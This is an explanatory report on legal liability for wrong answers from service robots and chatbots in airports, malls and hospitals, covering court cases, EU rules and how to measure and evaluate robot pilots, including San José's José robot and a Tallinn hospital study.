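German courts have since reached similar results. A chatbot on a cosmetic medicine practice's website wrongly called its two doctors specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm refused to treat the chatbot as a third party. The court held the doctors, who manage the company, responsible and prohibited the false claims, but allowed an appeal.

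In another German case, two Munich publishers sued Google because its AI search summaries had falsely linked them to fraud, according to Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers*. Boyd (2026) explains in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* that Google relied on its notice that AI can make mistakes. The court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves, Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*

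The judges also noted that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to verify every statement, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*. An airport would have a similar problem if it installed a robot to save people from searching for information, then argued that they should have searched anyway. But the claimants in the Google case were the subjects of the false statements, not people who had relied on them, and Google said the ruling was not final.

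The cases do not make companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable even if they were careful, though DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving in that direction. Moffatt won because the airline had been careless, and the Hamm court banned false advertising without awarding damages to a patient. An operator that has good test records and corrects errors promptly could still argue that it took reasonable care.

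That argument succeeded in China. In a case publicised in early 2026, a man sued a company whose chatbot had given him wrong information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the company, that the chatbot was a service and not a product, and that the company had taken reasonable care. Its chatbot was general-purpose, though, whereas Air Canada's answered questions about the airline's own fares.

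DLA Piper knew of no comparable US judgment as of June 2026. California's AB 316 law stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and how much of the fault was theirs.

### Who would pay for the missed flight

Suppose a traveller asks a robot about the Oslo flight at 14:35, is given the old gate number, and reaches the correct gate, 31, at 14:58, three minutes after it closes. She pays 200 euros for another ticket. If gate 31 is a 15-minute walk from the robot, the right answer would have got her there at 14:50, so the wrong answer made her miss the flight. If she had asked at 14:42, she would have arrived too late even with the right answer, and the robot's error would not have caused the expense.

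The airport would probably argue that she should have looked at a departure board. This is a better argument than Air Canada's, because travellers know that boards show gate changes, whereas Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website over another. The argument is weaker if the robot's screen displayed "live data" when the data were 17 minutes old.

Even if the airport was careless, the law may not cover a purely financial loss. Canadian and English courts sometimes award compensation for such losses to people who relied on a careless statement, but German law usually requires a contract or a similar relationship. In the United States, many courts limit these claims to information given for business transactions, which may exclude a holidaymaker's claim.

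A traveller misled by José might also have trouble bringing a claim, because the city of San José owns the airport and California law protects public bodies from claims over misrepresentation by their employees. It is unclear how a court would apply that protection to a robot.

### Who would pay for the injured patient

If a hospital robot tells a patient on insulin that she should fast, and she collapses with low blood sugar, her claim is stronger because she has suffered a physical injury and the hospital already owes its patients a duty of care.

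A British case about a human receptionist is a close parallel. In 2010, a man with a head injury went to an emergency department in Croydon, where the receptionist told him he would have to wait four to five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within about half an hour. He left after 19 minutes and later suffered permanent brain damage. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that the hospital had a duty not to give patients misleading information about waiting times, even through staff without medical training. A hospital could hardly avoid that duty by giving the receptionist's work to a robot.

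The table compares the claims that the traveller and the patient could make:

| Possible defendant | Missed flight | Injured patient |
|---|---|---|
| Airport or hospital | Controls the robot, but may owe nothing for a financial loss | The strongest claim |
| Airline or clinic | Strong if it runs the robot or its staff sent her there, otherwise weak | Strong if it supplied the wrong instruction |
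| Integrator | Weak, though the airport may recover money from it for a badly installed feed | Possible if it left out a safeguard against health advice |
| Maker | Fails if it supplied only a body that worked properly | Possible if it sold the body and the software as one product |
| Model supplier | Fails if the model repeated the record it received | Possible if the model invented the advice, but the supplier will blame missing safeguards |

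The traveller and the patient do not know which part failed, so both would normally claim first against the organisation that deployed the robot. That organisation can then try to recover any compensation it pays from its suppliers.

### New EU rules on defective products

New EU rules will make some claims easier for the patient, but not for the traveller. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product even when it runs in the cloud. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data.

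It excludes pure economic loss, so the traveller cannot use it to recover the price of a new ticket. If the robot had knocked her over and her injuries had made her miss the flight, that price could count as a loss resulting from the injury.

The rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. The 1985 directive still applies to a robot supplied earlier, even if it injures someone in 2028, unless a substantial modification has in effect made it a new product.

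Each member state also has to pass its own law, and many are late. By August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. Until a country passes its law, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

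**Is a wrong answer a defect?** The directive does not treat information, such as the contents of e-books and media files, as a product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view under the old rules in 2021, when it ruled that a newspaper that had printed harmful advice was not a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt.

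A wrong instruction that hospital staff typed into a database looks much like that column. One that a language model invents looks more like faulty software, but the courts have yet to decide this. A live flight feed might count as a component of the robot if the robot's maker controls or authorises it, because the directive treats the continuous traffic data in a navigation system as a component of that system.

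**Who counts as the manufacturer?** An operator can become one without building anything. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries. The directive also treats as manufacturers those who:

- put their own name on a product and so present themselves as its maker
- develop a product for their own use
- substantially modify a product outside the maker's control and then supply it or put it into service

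An airport that puts its own name and logo on a robot should make clear who built it. If the maker is outside the EU, an injured person can also claim from the importer. If several companies are liable for the same injury, the injured person can recover the full amount from any one of them, and no contract can take away that right.

National law still governs claims that depend on carelessness, including the traveller's claim. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with a member of the European Parliament. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over bringing the rules back.

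### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems. Breaking it can lead to a fine but does not entitle a misled visitor to compensation. The Act distinguishes the provider, which puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The deployer is usually the airport or hospital, and the provider is usually the maker or the integrator. An airport can be both if it commissions a robot and runs it under the airport's own name.

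| What the robot does | Who has duties | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks with visitors | Provider | Ensure people know they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Infers emotions from faces or voices | Deployer | Tell everyone exposed to it | 2 August 2026 |
| Infers emotions, or sorts emergency patients by urgency | Both | Meet the rules for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
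| Acts as a medical device that needs outside review | Both | Meet the rules for high-risk systems | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots among the systems covered by the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. There is an exception when this is already obvious, and visible mechanical parts make it more obvious. However, the Commission does not think a provider can rely on the exception if children, elderly people or other vulnerable members of the public may use the system, as they may in nearly every airport, mall and hospital. The guidelines are not binding, but following them takes little effort.

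A robot could begin with "Hello, I'm an AI system" and show the same words on its screen. A sound effect, a humanlike face or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough. The message must suit children and people with disabilities, and the robot must also say what it is when someone asks. The guidelines recommend reminders in riskier situations, including when the robot gives health advice.

This duty does not apply to a robot such as newme while it relays an employee's own words. If a language model writes the lines instead, as with one of the Teleco robots in Osaka, visitors must be able to tell that the words come from an AI, unless a person properly reviews and sends each line.

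Under the EU's AI Act, a hospital that used a robot to detect when patients look frightened would have to inform everyone whose face or voice the software analyses, including bystanders. The Act also bans most emotion recognition in workplaces, so a robot beside the reception desk must not analyse the receptionist's emotions.

The legal definition also includes inferring people's intentions from biometric data, so an operator should ask its supplier whether the definition could cover software that uses gaze or posture to judge if someone wants to talk. Sorting people by age or gender from their faces also requires a notice, for example when a mall robot uses a visitor's apparent age to choose an advertisement.

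A robot that asks about symptoms and ranks emergency patients by urgency is probably high-risk under the EU AI Act. Robots that give directions to the emergency department, or follow a fixed rule to send everyone who mentions symptoms to a nurse, do not rank patients. The European Commission published draft guidance on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026. According to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, the draft lists emergency triage systems among those that may qualify.

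The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late, but kept the duty to disclose an AI system. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, a deadline that may affect public hospitals.

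The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that only assists users does not count as one just because it runs inside a machine, but it can still count if its failure would endanger people.

### When health advice makes a robot a medical device

In both the EU and the United States, whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if the maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. The maker's instructions and advertising are evidence of that intention. Giving directions, opening hours or appointment times is not a medical purpose.

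A robot that tells visitors whether their chest pain can wait would be a medical device if its maker designed or promoted it for that purpose. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs a review by an outside body, and that requirement also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. An information robot does not become a medical device because it accidentally tells a patient to fast. But if the maker knows that patients regularly receive health advice from the robot and advertises this as a feature, a "not medical advice" disclaimer is unlikely to keep it from being classed as one.

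Whether US law regulates software as a medical device also depends on its intended use. The law excludes software for a hospital's administrative work and some software that helps health professionals make decisions. The second exclusion does not cover software that advises patients directly. A hospital robot that assesses symptoms could therefore need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration even if similar software for doctors does not.

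Other health rules can apply to a robot even if it is not a medical device. California requires hospitals and clinics to disclose when generative AI has produced a message about a patient's clinical information, and to explain how to reach a human. In a spoken exchange, the notice must come at both the beginning and the end. Administrative messages, such as appointment times, are exempt, and so are messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed.

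China and Japan have few rules specific to robots that give wrong answers. China's Civil Code makes those who run malls, airports and other public venues responsible for people's safety there, which helps someone injured by a robot more than someone who missed a flight because it gave them wrong directions. The Code also lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from either the producer or the seller. Japan's Product Liability Act covers only physical goods, so an injured person would have to argue that faulty software made the robot itself defective.

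### Whether responsibility can disappear

Some philosophers argue that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does, which Andreas Matthias described in 2004 as a "responsibility gap". Blaming the machine is pointless, and blaming its maker seems unfair if the maker couldn't predict what the machine would do after it had learned.

Responsibility is harder to settle when many parties are involved. At the airport, one company may have set the flight data to update every ten minutes, another may have trained a model that answers fluently, and the airport may have placed the robot in a busy spot near security. Each decision can look reasonable on its own, even though together they led the robot to send someone to the wrong gate.

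The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish worries instead that blame falls on the person closest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". A receptionist who has become the robot's handler is in this position. Visitors will complain to her, and her manager may ask why she did not notice the mistake, even though she could not change the database. After the kick in Xiangyang, the museum blamed the handler, but the museum's operator settled with the family, according to the OECD.

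Schneier replies in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If a company would be liable for a human writer's mistake, it should also be liable when software makes the same mistake. *Moffatt* supports this view, because the tribunal asked only whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot's words were accurate, not whether it could have predicted them exactly. Employers are also generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work, so a traveller misled by a careless receptionist can usually sue the employer instead.

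This reply is convincing about who should be responsible for the robot, but the misled person may still go uncompensated. An airport can be clearly responsible for a wrong gate number while the traveller gets nothing, because the law does not cover her loss or she can't prove what the robot said. The reply also does not protect the receptionist from being disciplined. An operator can reduce that risk by making one named manager responsible for the robot's answers and letting handlers switch off its speech without asking permission.

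### Making someone answer in practice

Contracts between the operator and its suppliers should state who corrects wrong answers and how quickly, who has access to the logs, and who pays for each kind of failure. Reed Smith advises companies to settle who is responsible for safety-related updates and to make sure they can get the information they would need to defend against a claim.

A limit on the supplier's liability can leave the operator to pay most of a claim. If a robot costs 3,000 euros a month and the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees, the operator can recover at most 36,000 euros from the supplier. After an injury that costs 500,000 euros, the operator or its insurer would have to pay the other 464,000. The limit applies only between the two companies and cannot reduce what the injured person may claim under the new EU directive.

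**Logs.** A transcript alone does not show why an answer was wrong. The log also needs the record that the software looked up, the time of that record's last update, the version of the model and what the screen showed. With these, the airport could work out what happened to the traveller who asked about Oslo at 14:35:

| What the log shows | Likely cause | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Heard "Oslo", found gate 24 in a record from 14:18 | The data were out of date | Whoever runs the data feed |
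| Heard "Oslo", found gate 31, said 24 | The software did not use the record correctly | The integrator, perhaps the model supplier |
| Heard "Porto", gave the gate for Porto | The robot misheard | The integrator or the speech recognition supplier |
| Heard "Oslo", found gate 31, said 31 | The traveller misheard or misremembered | Nobody |

A missing log can count against the operator. The tribunal in *Moffatt* accepted the customer's figure for the reduced fare because Air Canada, which was best placed to know the fare, had provided no evidence. Under the new EU directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume that a product was defective if the company does not comply.

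Keeping every record would conflict with data protection, since an operator should delete most transcripts after a few days. Storing transcripts separately from the history of gate changes solves part of the problem. The history contains no personal data, so the airport can keep it for years. The airport can keep a transcript longer only when someone complains or staff notice a serious error. The robot can also show a reference number after each answer, which a traveller can photograph to identify her exchange later.

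Moffatt waited 15 months for a decision about a few hundred dollars, and most travellers would give up sooner. Scanning a code on the robot to open a short complaint form would be much easier. The form should have fields for what the robot said, when, and what happened next, and go to someone who can correct the answer and approve a refund. People who can't use the form need a phone number or the information desk.

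The operator could decide in advance to pay up to 200 euros for rebooking whenever the log confirms that the robot gave the wrong gate and the traveller missed the flight. At nine missed flights a month, this would cost up to 1,800 euros, which is a lot for a robot that costs 3,000 to run and would give the airport a reason to fix the data feed.

Makers of medical devices must report serious incidents to the authorities, and the AI Act places a similar duty on providers of high-risk systems. Neither duty covers an ordinary greeting robot that sends people to the wrong gate. An operator can keep its own list of harmful answers and near misses, and require suppliers to warn it when the same fault appears at another site. If a model invents fasting instructions in one hospital, other hospitals using the same software need to know the same day.

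**Insurance.** An operator's general liability policy may cover a visitor who falls over the robot but not one who loses money because of its advice. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard clauses they can use to exclude harm from generative AI. The operator should describe the robot to its insurer in writing and ask about four cases: a physical injury, an injury caused by wrong advice, a purely financial loss and a leak of recorded conversations. Reed Smith recommends reviewing product liability, cyber and technology policies together, because a single failure could be covered by any of them or by none.

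## Measuring how people use the robot

To find out what share of the public a robot serves, the operator has to count people at each step between passing the robot and acting on its answer. The log kept for complaints also records how many people spoke to the robot, but not how many walked past it or looked at it and went to ask someone else.

### Where people drop out

| Step | What counts | How to count it |
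|---|---|---|
| Pass | Crossing a marked zone around the robot | Overhead counter, or an observer with a clicker |
| Notice | Turning the head towards the robot | Observer |
| Stop | Standing within three metres and facing it for at least three seconds | Observer or depth camera |
| Speak | Saying anything to the robot | The robot's log, checked against an observer's count |
| Ask a real question | Asking for something the person needs | Transcript, plus what the person does next |
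| Get a correct answer | The reply matches the facts | Staff grade the transcripts |
| Act on it | Setting off the right way | Observer watches the first 30 metres |

The three-metre and three-second thresholds are arbitrary, but the operator should fix them before counting starts and keep them for the whole pilot. Observers can't watch all week, so they work in periods of perhaps 20 minutes, spread over busy and quiet hours.

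Suppose 10,000 people pass a robot in a week:

| Step | People | Share of the previous step | Share of passers-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 10,000 | | 100% |
| Stop | 800 | 8% | 8% |
| Speak | 400 | 50% | 4% |
| Ask a real question | 240 | 60% | 2.4% |
| Get a correct answer | 170 | 71% | 1.7% |

The robot gave correct answers to 1.7 percent of passers-by and to 71 percent of real questions. Most people crossing a terminal already know where they are going, so the first figure alone does not show that the robot performed poorly. To find out how many people need help, staff could interview 200 passers-by some distance from the robot. If 10 of them need directions or information, about 500 of the 10,000 passers-by do, and the robot answered roughly a third of those people correctly.

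The table also helps the operator decide what to improve. If better data raised the share of correct answers from 71 to 90 percent, the robot would help 216 people a week instead of 170. If a bigger sign got 1,200 people to stop instead of 800, and they behaved like the first 800, the robot would help 255. But it would also fail to help 105 instead of 70, so it makes sense to improve the answers first.

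The last step, whether people rely on the robot's answer, is the hardest to count. Some people who get a correct answer will go straight to the information desk and ask again. This is sensible for someone with a flight to catch, but the robot then saves the staff no time.

### Why people stop

Many people who talk to a robot don't need anything from it. Koike, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives You to Interact?*, filmed a small Sota humanoid for two days beside the map in an Osaka mall. The robot used a language model and a database of mall information, and its screen showed animated routes to shops.

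In 17 hours of video, the researchers found 232 groups (565 people) that stopped to look at the robot. Of these, 163 spoke to it, and 110 of those ran into at least one failure. The most common failure was bad timing, with the robot and the visitor talking over each other 81 times. The robot gave wrong directions 18 times.

The researchers then inferred from the video why each group had stopped:

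| Motive | Groups | Smooth conversation | Problem, then a reasonable reply | No real conversation | Watched in silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted directions or information | 65 | 25 | 17 | 16 | – |
| Wanted to test the robot | 73 | 19 | 23 | 22 | – |
| Were curious about it | 85 | 9 | – | 15 | 51 |
| Wanted a child to try it | 28 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 12 |

Some groups had more than one motive, and a dash in the table means the paper gives no figure. Only 65 of the 232 groups (28 percent) came because they needed something, and 42 of those 65 (65 percent) eventually got a reasonable reply. Nobody counted the passers-by, so the share of mall visitors that the robot helped is unknown.

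Some people asked the robot questions only to test it, which makes real questions harder to count. They often asked for directions because the robot's screen suggested it, then interrupted the answer or walked away in the opposite direction. Although one asked, "Where is my boss?", most of their questions would look real in a transcript, and counting them could roughly double the apparent demand for directions. An observer can correct for this by watching where people go.

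The researchers judged people's motives without interviewing anyone. The robot was also small and toy-like, and mall visitors may have more time to play than patients or travellers. A mall operator who wants entertainment could be pleased that 51 groups enjoyed the robot enough to stand and watch it silently, but a hospital that wants fewer questions at reception would have to look mainly at the 65.

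### José at Gate 24

San José's airport began a four-month pilot of the humanoid robot José on 24 March 2026. According to the airport's press release, the robot would give travellers at Gate 24 live information in more than 50 languages. The local start-up IntBot developed José and called the pilot its first airport deployment.

José can walk, but IntBot fixed it to a base behind an information desk. The company said that a loss of power in a crowd could be dangerous, according to *Why humanoid robots are taking off at airports* (2026), a Miami Herald article produced by the technology firm Nebius. The precaution was sensible because the robot weighs about 69 kilograms and, according to Fox News, runs for two hours on a charge. José therefore could not lead anyone to a gate, but it looked up flight status and floor plans through a data connection and gave directions.

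International Airport Review reports that the pilot was meant to assess José's effect on customer service, accessibility and passenger engagement, and that wider use would depend on the results. In its announcement, the airport set no threshold for success on any of these measures.

The only detailed figures come from the first nine days. Mugglehead's *Humanoid robot gives people directions at San José Mineta International Airport* (2026), an article in an investment magazine, reports nearly 30,000 interactions but does not say who counted them or how. That is about 3,300 a day, or on average one every 19 seconds if the robot worked 18 hours a day and one every 13 seconds if it worked 12.

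These are unlikely to have been separate conversations. If a conversation lasts 40 seconds on average and the robot talks to one group at a time, it can have at most 1,620 in 18 hours, even without pauses. José would have had about 185 conversations an hour, whereas the Osaka robot drew about 14 groups an hour, including those who only looked.

Passenger numbers are another reason to doubt the figure of 3,300 conversations a day. San José Mineta International Airport's *Monthly Activity Report* (2026) for March lists 384,168 boarding passengers, or about 12,400 a day. José would have had about one conversation for every four people boarding anywhere in the airport, although the robot stood at a single gate.

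The count may instead include every sentence a visitor spoke, every greeting the robot gave, or every person its camera detected. KTVU's *Flying out of San Jose?* describes a traveller who asked José where to have lunch. The robot asked what she felt like eating, she said she would love a burger, and it named a restaurant. A log could record her one question as two exchanges or four utterances. If José's software counted an average of eight events per conversation, 3,300 interactions a day would be about 410 conversations, which is high but possible.

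Mugglehead lists the most common requests as flight status and gates (325 mentions), food and drink (264) and restrooms (54). These total 643, about 2 percent of 30,000 conversations. About two-thirds of the conversations were social, but the remaining third would still be some 10,000, and the three topics would cover only 6 percent of those. Travellers may have asked about many other things, or someone may have counted the topics in only a small sample.

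The language figures are more useful. In the first nine days, 26 percent of exchanges were in a language other than English, including 15 percent in Spanish. In June, IntBot's product manager gave a similar figure, 25 percent, and said she had expected about 10. No single employee at a desk could cover Spanish, Chinese, Hindi, Vietnamese, French, Tagalog and Russian, so a robot may help most by answering in many languages. Readers can't tell whether it did unless the airport publishes the share of correct answers in each language.

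The four-month pilot ended in late July. As of early December 2026, neither the airport nor IntBot appears to have published the results or said whether José was still in use. The pilot shows that many travellers were willing to engage with a humanoid, but it is unclear how many of them got a correct answer or whether staff at the information booth had fewer questions to answer.

A pilot should report use per thousand passers-by, because the number of interactions depends partly on how busy the site is. San José's mayor had expected the robot José to help thousands of World Cup visitors, but total passengers at San José Mineta International Airport fell 7 percent from a year before. The airport's June figures show 20,872 passengers boarding international flights, 27 percent fewer than in June 2025. Fans may have used other airports or arrived on domestic flights. If José's interactions had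 also fallen by 7 percent, use per passenger would not have changed.

### A poster and an intern in Tallinn

In *Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction With a Socially Assistive Robot in Pediatric Health Care*, Leoste, Rakić and colleagues (2026) observed a Temi V3, a wheeled robot with a screen and a voice, in the outpatient lobby of Tallinn Children's Hospital in Estonia, and counted the people who walked past it. The robot, which staff called Lulu, could guide families to rooms, give some information about the hospital and entertain waiting children.

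The researchers kept the robot, its software and its location the same and varied only the support people received. For two days in May 2025, the robot stood in the lobby without explanation. For two days in early June, a poster gave the robot's name, its purpose and some hints on using it. A week later, a hospital intern stood nearby for two days and invited people to try it. One observer counted everyone who crossed the area, and another recorded what they did near the robot.

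| | Robot alone | With poster | With intern |
|---|---|---|---|
| People passing | 257 | 160 | 258 |
| Looked at it | 8 (3.1%) | 30 (18.8%) | 80 (31.0%) |
| Approached | 2 (0.8%) | 12 (7.5%) | 44 (17.1%) |
| Touched it | 2 (0.8%) | 6 (3.8%) | 18 (7.0%) |
| Used the screen or an app | 2 (0.8%) | 4 (2.5%) | 14 (5.4%) |
| Children among those passing | 42% | 75% | 66% |

Without support, almost everyone ignored the robot, even though it sometimes spoke on its own. The poster got many more people to look, but the rise from two users to four is small enough to be due to chance. Even with an intern inviting them, about 95 percent of passersby did not use the screen.

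Children may account for part of the increase. The observers described them as more responsive than adults, and many more of the people passing were children in the second and third periods. The researchers did not record which actions came from children. As a rough check, if every look had come from a child, the share of children who looked would still have risen from 7 percent to 25 percent and then 47 percent, so the mix of visitors can't explain the whole rise in looking.

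The three periods came one after another and each lasted only two days, so other differences between the days could have contributed to the results. The observers could not tell when the same person passed twice. Leoste and colleagues ran no statistical tests and describe the results as associations, which is all this design can support. The study also did not record whether people reached the right room.

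Interviews with 12 staff members help explain how useful they found the robot. When one employee did not know where room A2071 was, they could say "let's look at Lulu", and the family would leave with the robot. Others complained that it was slow, sometimes failed to charge and did not work in Russian, which many visitors spoke, and nobody was sure who was responsible for it.

People used the robot most when an intern stood beside it and introduced it, but the hospital had no one to spare for that job afterwards. If a pilot has a helper beside the robot and the permanent service does not, the pilot's figures will overestimate later use. The helper could also tell families where their room is without the robot, so the operator should compare the robot and helper together with the helper alone.

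### When the robot is no longer new

The novelty effect is the extra interest people take in a robot because it is new to them. This interest fades as they get used to the robot, so usage counts from opening week are a poor guide to use a few months later.

The clearest multi-week evidence comes from places where the same people meet the robot every day. In a trial published in 2004, Takayuki Kanda and colleagues put two English-speaking Robovie robots in a Japanese elementary school for 18 days. Pupils interacted with them often in the first week and much less in the second, though some kept coming. In 2005, Rachel Gockley and colleagues reported on Valerie, a robot receptionist that had spent nine months in a university building. Many people still used it daily, but few interactions lasted more than 30 seconds.

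An airport differs from a school because most visitors are seeing the robot for the first time, even in the robot's fourth month there. José's figures fit this. About two-thirds of its conversations were social in the first nine days, and in June its maker put the share at around three-quarters. If the novelty had worn off, the share of practical questions would probably have grown. Both figures are rough, though, and may be based on different definitions.

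The robot's novelty should fade faster in a hospital where patients come every week, or in a mall with regular customers. Staff at every site get used to the robot, and those who introduced it to visitors in the first week may stop doing so.

Suppose 300 people a day would stop at a robot however long it had been there, and novelty attracts another 500 on the first day. If the extra interest halves every week, the number who stop after t weeks is

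300 + 500 × 2⁻ᵗ.

That gives 800 people on the first day, 550 after one week, 331 after four weeks and 302 after eight. An operator who based staffing or advertising on the first day would expect more than twice as many people as were coming later.

The number of people who stop at the robot can fall without making it much less useful. If those who lose interest mostly came to take pictures, the number of correct answers to real questions may hardly change. The operator should therefore plot each step separately, week by week, and base its decision on the later weeks. If the robot keeps no record of individuals, observers can ask a sample of users whether they have tried it before.

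### What field counts leave out

In the Osaka mall, groups averaged 2.4 people, so the same two days produced 232 interactions counted by group or 565 counted by person. Either unit works as long as passers-by are counted the same way.

The Osaka researchers judged that 194 of the 565 people, about a third, were of school age or younger. Children may stop several times and press everything on the screen, which raises the counts without adding real questions. Observers can count adults and children separately at each step. The Tallinn team's records did not allow separate counts.

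Staff, security guards and project managers encourage people to try a robot. At least one researcher was close by throughout the Osaka trial. Observers should mark every interaction that began with an invitation, including one from the robot itself. If a robot greets everybody, its log can count many greetings as conversations even though nobody replied.

A robot's log doesn't record people who take a longer route to avoid it, or who give up on a question because it has replaced a help desk. The operator can count how many people use each side of the corridor on days with and without the robot. If 40 percent take the far side without the robot and 55 percent with it, people are probably avoiding it. The operator can then use questionnaires to find out why.

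A robot may correctly answer 170 questions that a touch screen in the same spot would also have answered, so the count alone doesn't show what the robot adds. Before the humanoid José, San José's airport had three robots called Norma, Amelia and Piper, which danced, took photos and showed a map on a 32-inch touch screen in six languages, according to KQED. The airport also has an information booth, where a volunteer told KTVU that he reunites people with their lost phones as well as answering questions. José's pilot could have compared the humanoid with a similar touch screen and with the booth.

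### Deciding in advance what counts as success

Almost any result can look encouraging if the operator has not chosen a standard beforehand. In 2016, Hilton put a robot called Connie in the lobby of a hotel in McLean, Virginia. Fortune (2016) reported that an executive vice president said Hilton did not want to test things just to be "gimmicky and cute", but after almost a month he was still unsure how the company would evaluate the robot.

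An operator can avoid this by writing down its thresholds before the robot arrives. For an airport information robot they might be:

| Measure, over the last four weeks | Keep | Change and retest | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to real questions | 90% or more | 70 to 89% | Under 70% |
| Additional questions answered per day, compared with a screen | 40 or more | 15 to 39 | Under 15 |
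| Cost per additional answer | Up to €3 | €3 to €6 | Over €6 |
| Handler's time per day | Up to 1 hour | 1 to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |

The operator keeps the robot only if it meets every "keep" threshold, and removes it if any result falls in a "stop" range. Otherwise, the operator makes a change and retests once. These numbers are only examples. A mall that uses the robot for entertainment might replace the first two rows with the number of people who stay for at least a minute, and a hospital would need a stricter limit for questions that involve health.

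The robot in the earlier example answered 71 percent of 240 real questions correctly, just above the "stop" range. Allowing for chance, its true rate is plausibly between about 65 and 77 percent. That whole range is too low to keep the robot as it is, but it includes both rates that would call for changing the robot and rates that would call for removing it. With only 50 questions, the range would be about 58 to 84 percent. The operator should decide beforehand what to do if a result is this close to a threshold, such as counting for another two weeks.

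The second row requires counting the questions asked at the staffed desk on days with the robot and on days with a screen in its place. Assigning the days at random keeps the busy Fridays from all being robot days.

Measuring whether a robot reduces the number of questions at the desk can take longer than people expect. Suppose the daily number of questions has a standard deviation of 60. With n days with the robot and n days without it, the margin of error for the difference in daily averages is about 1.96 × 60 × √(2/n). For 14 days of each, that is 44 questions a day, so a four-week pilot could easily miss a real reduction of 30. With 60 days of each, the margin falls to 21. A four-month pilot like San José's is long enough to detect such a reduction, provided the robot is absent on half of the days.

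The pilot plan should set a decision date and say which weeks count. Weekly results vary by chance, so a manager who can end the pilot after any good week will eventually get one. In a 16-week pilot, the first four weeks could be used to make repairs and let the novelty fade, the next eight to compare the robot with a screen, and the last four for a final check under normal staffing.

An injury, an unexpected movement near a visitor or an answer that could have caused serious harm should be enough to stop the robot the same day, however good the other figures are. The person who authorizes a restart should not work for the manufacturer or have a reputation that depends on the launch.

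The plan also has to limit the number of retests. Otherwise, the operator can always change the microphone, the sign or the language model and try for another month. The robot will then never fail the pilot, and the pilot will become a permanent service without anyone having decided to introduce one.

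## Measuring what people think of the robot

Counts show how many people used a robot, but not what they thought of it or whether people who walked past minded having it there. Questionnaires can help measure both, but people sometimes use "acceptance" to mean willingness to use a robot and sometimes to mean willingness to have it around. For example, a patient may not mind having a robot in the lobby but still take all their questions to the receptionist.

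### What the main questionnaires cover

Many acceptance questionnaires derive from the Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis published in 1989 to explain why people do or don't use new software. In this model, people's intention to use a system depends mainly on how useful and easy to use they think it is. A later version, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, added the influence of other people and the practical support available.

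Neither model was designed for a machine that talks. Heerink, Kröse and Evers adapted the later one for older people and social robots in *Assessing acceptance of assistive social agent technology by older adults* (2010), adding social factors such as whether the robot seems pleasant to talk to. Their version, the Almere model, has 41 statements and includes enjoyment, which Heerink, Kröse and colleagues had explored as a possible influence on acceptance in *Enjoyment, Intention to Use And Actual Use of a Conversational Robot*.

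| Questionnaire | What the score describes | One item, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Almere model | Older people's acceptance of a robot | I would follow the robot's advice |
| Godspeed | Impressions of a robot as humanlike, alive, likeable, intelligent and safe | Rate the robot from unpleasant to pleasant |
| Robotic Social Attributes Scale | Impressions of warmth, competence and discomfort | How closely do you associate the robot with "reliable"? |
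| Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale | Dislike of robots in general | I would feel nervous standing in front of a robot |
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI | Expected reliability | What percentage of the time will the robot work properly? |
| Acceptability E-Scale | Satisfaction with using a system | How much did you enjoy using it? |
| System Usability Scale | How usable people find a system | I found it easy to use |

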